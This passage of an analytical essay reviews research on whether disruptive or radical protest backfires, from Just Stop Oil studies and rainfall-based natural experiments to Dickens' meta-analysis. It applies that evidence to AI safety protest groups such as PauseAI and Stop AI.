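Older evidence comes from donations. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", examined donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970, as Waging Nonviolence (2022) recounts. He argued that the rise of more radical Black organisations had led white donors to give money to moderate ones. Donations are stronger evidence than survey answers, but it is hard to tell whether the radical activity or the moderates' success came first. Simpson and colleagues point out that activists sometimes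 turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

### Just Stop Oil's three years of protest

Both of Social Change Lab's climate surveys covered a few weeks. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers Just Stop Oil's whole campaign, from its launch in 2022 until the group announced an end to disruptive protest in March 2025. Davis is the Bristol psychologist who questioned whether disliking protesters leads people to reject their demands. He and Finnerty declare that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

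Social Change Lab distinguishes four things people may mean when they call a protest counterproductive: it turned the public against the demand, turned the public against the wider movement, damaged policy on the issue, or increased repression of protest.

Just Stop Oil got far more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but much of it was hostile and concerned crime and disorder. Only about 14% of the newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. In a small, unrepresentative survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The number of articles about licences still rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of the group. Berglund and colleagues think the protests probably helped make the issue more prominent, though when coverage of the group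 was at its highest, the stories focused on the activists and coverage of licences did not keep pace.

Concern about climate change hardly changed over the period, but opinion on banning new licences shifted temporarily. More people supported a ban than opposed it in May 2023, more opposed it by July, and by February 2025 opinion had returned to roughly where it started. Berglund and colleagues attribute the swing to the Conservative government, which was arguing for new licences on grounds of energy security. Most people who changed their minds were Conservative voters, and few members of the public knew that Just Stop Oil was demanding a ban.

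This makes a direct backlash unlikely, but an indirect one is harder to rule out. The energy secretary called Labour, which favoured a ban, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". If the group's unpopularity helped ministers discredit the policy, the protests could have contributed to the swing even among voters who did not know what the protesters wanted. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept its ban, so any such damage did not decide the policy.

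There is stronger evidence that disruptive protest leads to repression. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify new protest laws, which police then used mainly against the group. In a 2023 survey, only 29% favoured prison for nonviolent, disruptive protest such as blocking a road, though a majority in a 2024 poll welcomed the long sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. Berglund and colleagues regard the effect on other climate groups as unresolved, and say that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

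### The review of protest outcomes

In 2022, Social Change Lab also published a literature review by Özden and Sam Glover on what protest movements achieve, focusing on large and unusually influential ones. Özden and Glover rated their confidence in each finding mainly by how many sound studies supported it.

| Confidence | Findings |
|---|---|
| Strong | Protest movements can have significant short-term effects, and can achieve intended outcomes in North America and Western Europe |
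| Medium | They can shift voting by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%, and can influence public discourse |
| Low | They can influence policy and policymakers' beliefs, succeed in the Global South, and have significant long-term effects on opinion and discourse |

One successful movement is enough to show that protest "can" work, but campaigners want to know how often it does.

In *Do Protests Work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) checked the review against what he considered the best evidence. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. He excluded laboratory experiments because people may behave differently outside the lab. He also excluded ordinary observational studies because a link between protests and votes may only mean that people protest where a cause is already popular. That left five natural experiments, in which chance affected where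 protests took place or how many people joined.

In most of them, the chance event was rain. Suppose a movement plans rallies across the country on one day, and unexpected rain keeps people at home in some counties but not others, for reasons unrelated to local politics. If the counties that stayed dry later move further towards the movement's side, the rallies probably caused the difference. Researchers use rainfall relative to what is normal for the place and date, so that they are not just comparing wet regions with dry ones.

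Researchers can also test the rainfall method by checking whether rain on days without protests predicts votes. Rain on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held its rallies, predicted a lower Republican vote afterwards. It did not predict the vote in 2008, before the rallies, and rain on almost any other date had a weaker association with later votes. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a similar test, because rainfall a month before most of the protests predicted votes nearly as well as rainfall during them. Dickens therefore excluded the study.

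Dickens pooled the Tea Party result with studies of the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970. Nonviolent protest was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in vote share (standard error 0.48, p = 0.001). The Earth Day figure measures support for environmental spending, which he used as a stand-in for votes. To see how much unpublished null results might matter, he added an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. This halved the estimate to 0.80 points, which was only just statistically significant. However, the studies compare rainy places with dry ones, and some people protest in the rain, so the comparison understates the effect of a whole protest.

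Violent protest had the opposite result. The political scientist Omar Wasow applied the rainfall method to violent Black protests in the 1960s, and Dickens used his data to estimate a loss of 5.56 points in vote share among white voters. The standard error is 2.48, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Wasow also found that nonviolent protests helped, but Dickens excluded that result because it relied on observational data. When Dickens pooled the violent protests with the nonviolent ones, the average gain fell to 1.06 points and was no longer statistically significant. The case that protest wins votes therefore depends on analyzing violent and nonviolent protest separately, which Dickens considered justified because their results differed so sharply and other research pointed the same way.

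Dickens put the probability that protests work, at least in some contexts, at 90%. He found that Özden and Glover had been too ready to infer cause from weak studies. He agreed with their main conclusions but thought "medium" might be a better word than "strong". He called the 2–5% shift in voting fair as an optimistic expectation, which was perhaps generous, since the two estimates of vote share in his own pool are 1.55 and 2.48 points.

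All the protests Dickens pooled were large, nationwide and American. He notes that their aims cannot have been far outside the political mainstream, given how many people took part, and that a protest for a more radical position might be more likely to backfire. He also has very little evidence about disruption. The Tea Party rallies, the Women's March and Earth Day relied on large crowds, and the loss Wasow found came from violence. A small, nonviolent blockade is different from both, so neither the gain of 1.59 points nor the loss of 5.56 is a good estimate of its effect.

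## How has the research been used in the AI dispute, and does it carry over?

Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for AI protest, so people arguing about PauseAI and Stop AI have borrowed from studies of other causes. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of PauseAI's critics there share its fears but doubt that protesters help.

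### The activist's dilemma on the forums

In a LessWrong post, one writer argued that AI safety should keep its distance from activism altogether. The writer agreed with PauseAI's goal and accepted that the group does not destroy art or close roads, but thought its resemblance to groups that do would lead the public to distrust AI safety. A commenter quoted the abstract of the 2020 paper, but allowed that moderate protest might be useful and suggested that consistently avoiding extreme behaviour would be an interesting test of a group.

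That is a fair reading of the paper, and it weakens the post's case. Participants in the 2020 study judged protesters by what they had done. The researchers did not ask about a peaceful group whose placards resembled a disruptive group's, so the experiments support a warning about blockades rather than about PauseAI's style. A PauseAI member replied that the group deliberately borrowed Extinction Rebellion's look to make its protests recognisable. In this member's experience, people mostly thought PauseAI was naive, had technical objections or suspected that Elon Musk was behind it.

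Another commenter defended radicals, believing that every successful nonviolent push for major political change, including Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's, had a radical fringe that the main movement disowned. The commenter argued that officials can safely ignore a peaceful movement with no fringe, but if a fringe is recruiting from the movement, refusing to compromise makes the fringe stronger. Someone else pointed out that King had endorsed sit-ins and marches that blocked streets. The commenter agreed and redefined the fringe as people who use violence or destruction.

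After that correction, the argument no longer supports Stop AI's blockades, which resemble King's sit-ins more than the violent fringe. It is also weak evidence that any radical fringe helps, because failed movements had radicals too, and a list of successes cannot show whether the radicals contributed. The argument also relies on a different mechanism from the contrast effect that Simpson and colleagues measured. In their experiments, members of the public warmed to a moderate group. The argument concerns officials giving way to a threat, which they could do without any change in public opinion.

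A critic cited the 2017 working paper in a separate argument with a PauseAI organiser, who was explaining the logic of disruptive protest, which PauseAI itself does not use. The organiser said that if people support the cause but can't stand the methods, the protesters have won approval for the thing that matters. The critic answered that the approval might have existed before the protest and fallen because of it, and quoted the paper's results for the fictional animal rights group. Average support for the movement was 3.07 after a peaceful march, 2.60 after an extreme protest and 2.62 after a highly extreme one. On those figures, breaking the law reduced support for the group, and more extreme action did not reduce it further.

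The organiser replied that the paper mostly measured support for the movement, which is different from support for the cause or willingness to turn up at future protests. The organiser conceded that the Trump experiment showed some harm to the cause, but noted that opinion about Trump is unusually polarised and that PauseAI's protests are legal in any case.

The distinction is correct, and much of the later climate research depends on it. But it is not enough to defend disruption, because the published paper reported lower support for the cause as well. The argument about legality is stronger. The paper gives no reason to abandon lawful marches, which usually did better than the extreme protests. But it made few comparisons between marches and no protest, so a PauseAI march could do better than a blockade and still achieve nothing.

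Holly Elmore of PauseAI US relies much less on studies. On LessWrong, a critic worried that many people would first hear of extinction risk from "those crazy fringe protestors", and that AI companies would gladly link anti-technology protest with violence. Elmore called the fear of backfire baseless and said that small protests were the only way to get to big ones. Her San Francisco protests then steadily drew 25 to 40 people. Another commenter recalled that campaigns over internet freedom and a German railway station had been large almost from the start, but Elmore suspected that they had grown out of years of earlier organising.

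When asked for evidence, Elmore said that no great dataset existed and that she was confident in her own model of social change. She likewise told Dickens that his review of protest research should only "tweak" that model. Elmore is right that nobody has shown that small lawful protests backfire, but their benefits are also unproven.

### Which group is the radical flank?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht used radical flank research to argue against mass campaigning. He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, provided people see the moderates as clearly distinct and cannot link them to the activists. He thinks AI safety fails that condition because the same donors are likely to fund both the movement and the policy organisations, and because an established training programme for AI safety careers had begun steering young people into movement-building.

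Leicht counts expert policy organisations as the moderates and PauseAI as part of the radical flank. So even if PauseAI convinced everyone that it has nothing to do with Stop AI, that would not solve the problem he describes.

His argument applies better to officials than to the public. Few voters know who funds an AI policy group, and Simpson and colleagues did not test whether shared funding weakens the contrast effect. But Leicht reports that senior officials in the US administration already watch the field's funding and readily dismiss advice they can trace to its major donors. He contrasts this with a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove, in his view because the opposition looked genuinely grassroots.

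PauseAI US had organised letters to Congress against the moratorium. Leicht explains this by saying that PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with the campaign led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. That may be true, but then the episode shows only that a small AI safety campaign did not discredit the wider opposition, and a large one might have.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab is more hopeful, although she too warns that a radical flank can do damage. She gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but, in her organisation's view, helped moderate groups win policy changes on home insulation. She also thinks climate groups with very different tactics can help one another because they share an overall goal, and she wonders whether AI groups could ever agree on one. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety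 movement ready?*, describe the movement as small, concentrated in the Global North and split between people who prioritise present harms and people who prioritise extinction. With that split, a radical group can win attention for a demand that the moderates do not share.

Dickens opposes blockades on purely practical grounds. He thinks Stop AI is morally justified in nonviolently obstructing companies whose products might kill everyone, but in late 2025 he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US instead. In a post that year on whether disruptive or violent protests work, he wrote that he had not previously looked at the evidence on disruption and now found it ambiguous. He is fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help, but less so about small ones. He counted the lack of any big visible effect from PauseAI's protests over the previous year as weak evidence against them.

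### Obstruction as an end in itself

Stop AI has a reason for blockades that does not depend on public opinion. KQED reports that before the doors were chained in February 2025, Kirchner told the crowd they would try to prevent OpenAI from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, the group said its members would be arrested and plead necessity. It hoped that if they won, they would be legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped causing harm. The group acknowledged that climate activists had had mixed results with this defence.

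Opinion surveys can't refute this plan, because a blockade that stops dangerous work does so whatever passers-by think. But chaining an office door does not stop computers in a data centre, and staff can work elsewhere until police clear the entrance. The legal route has also gone badly. A jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 (Local News Matters, *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters*, 2026), and an acquittal would not have bound the next jury. Blockades on this scale can therefore matter mainly through people's reactions, which researchers studying backfire try to measure.

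Another practical objection to disruption does not depend on public opinion either. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, comparing AI protest with campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops, doubted that disruption would necessarily turn the public hostile, but was hesitant about it mainly because a blockade might alienate the AI safety cause's allies inside the companies.

### Can people tell the groups apart?

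No published experiment or poll appears to have tested reactions to AI protest tactics. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's director sought money for experiments with about 1,500 people or more, but these were meant to compare messages rather than tactics. Vandeweerdt and her colleagues showed people real news articles about environmental protest, and researchers could do the same with coverage of Stop AI. Until then, the best available approach is to ask how closely AI protest resembles the cases researchers have studied.

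Simpson and colleagues gave their participants a description of each group, which made the contrast between radicals and moderates clear. News readers often see the groups presented together. After the attack on Altman's home, Goldman covered PauseAI and Stop AI in a single article, and PauseAI had to respond to online commentators who called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". Even Transformer, which specialises in AI, added a note to its guide to protest groups clarifying that not all of them opposed every form of AI. PauseAI also complained about the label "anti-AI".

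Similar names make it harder to tell groups apart. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that PauseAI and PauseAI US will share credit whatever disclaimers they issue, unless one of them changes its name. They would presumably share blame too. PauseAI and Stop AI may have the same problem, though their names differ more. People who cannot tell two groups apart cannot prefer one to the other, so a positive radical flank effect is less likely for these groups than in the experiments, and shared blame is more likely.

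### How firm is support for the cause?

If Nylund is right that the climate cause survives unpopular protests because most people already think it urgent, an equally popular AI cause might survive them too. Support for regulating AI looks broad. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In Britain, 89% want an independent AI regulator with real powers.

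But PauseAI and Stop AI are asking for a pause or a ban, chiefly to prevent extinction, and people can want a regulator without wanting a pause or a ban. Fear of losing control of AI also seems much less stable than support for rules. According to the same essay, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Protest may shift opinions more easily while they are still changing, whether toward the protesters' view or away from it.

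In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. As *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarises the results, the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made people to act:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

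The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index is relative. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Fear and action may also have different triggers. In Social Change Lab research reported in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

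The trial tested messages, not tactics, so it cannot show whether a blockade backfires. It does suggest that Stop AI has chosen a difficult message. People who feel little urge to act on the risk of extinction may also see little excuse for chaining a door, although nobody has tested this. If the public preferred the students who occupied the Washington lobby to Stop AI, the reason could be the students' message, which included complaints about jobs and drinking water, rather than their tactics.

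A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum was harsher, likening a blockade of an AI company to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century because scientists have not reached a consensus on AI risk like the one on climate change. The comparison understates how many people already want AI regulated, but the doubt about copying climate tactics is reasonable. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), a member of Social Change Lab similarly said people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it".

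Animal rights may be a closer parallel than climate for a demand that most people have not yet accepted. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* describes case studies in which awareness of protests initially made attitudes towards animals more negative. If people react to a ban on advanced AI as they do to animal rights, the reassuring climate results will be a poor guide to how AI protests affect opinion.

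### Targets and numbers

Stop AI has mostly obstructed the company it objects to, which might seem fairer to observers than stopping commuters. But it has also blocked a road. Its notice for an early trial listed two blockades of OpenAI's entrance and one of the road outside another OpenAI building, on 12 September 2024. There is not much evidence that a well-chosen target protects a group from losing support. The target made no difference in Nylund's climate experiments, and blocking a clinic reduced support for the anti-abortion activists in the 2020 paper. Hunger strikes are harder to classify by target, because they endanger the protester.

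The small size of AI protests is a bigger problem in applying the research on real protests. In the Tea Party study that Dickens reviewed, each protester was associated with 12.59 extra Republican votes. Applying that ratio to the 300 or so people who marched in London in February 2026 gives nearly 3,800 votes, which is a poor estimate because the Tea Party's rallies were nationwide and its supporters had an obvious party to vote for. Stop AI's gatherings are smaller than the London march. Gazetteer SF counted about 20 members at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial.

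Small campaigns can win when they target a decision they can influence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in enthusiasm. But the petitioners only needed to stop one local project, while PauseAI needs governments to restrain an industry.

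The campaign against GM crops is a more ambitious precedent. *Go Mobilize?* credits protesters with bringing about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, against powerful companies and without a clear disaster to point to. But it is a single success, and similar campaigns may have failed.

### Does public opinion decide AI policy?

Most of the experiments measured what ordinary people think, but executives and officials decide what happens to AI. A study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on policy. ControlAI won over more than 100 British parliamentarians with a team of only three. If policy usually depends so little on public opinion, a blockade that annoys the public may do less damage than its critics fear, and a march that pleases the public may do less good than its organisers hope.

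*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that lobbying works best on quiet, technical issues, and that public opinion matters more once an issue starts to decide elections. PauseAI's supporters think protest helps make AI such an issue. One of them said that politicians ask lobbyists, "if this is important, where are the protests?" Leicht agrees that politicians look for signs of wider concern, but expects them to discount a movement they believe donors have manufactured. He points out that a politician gains little from the votes of 5,000 campaigners, and courts them only if they seem to represent many more people. By that standard, a handful of people chaining a door gives a politician very little evidence of wider concern, even if most voters who hear about it approve.
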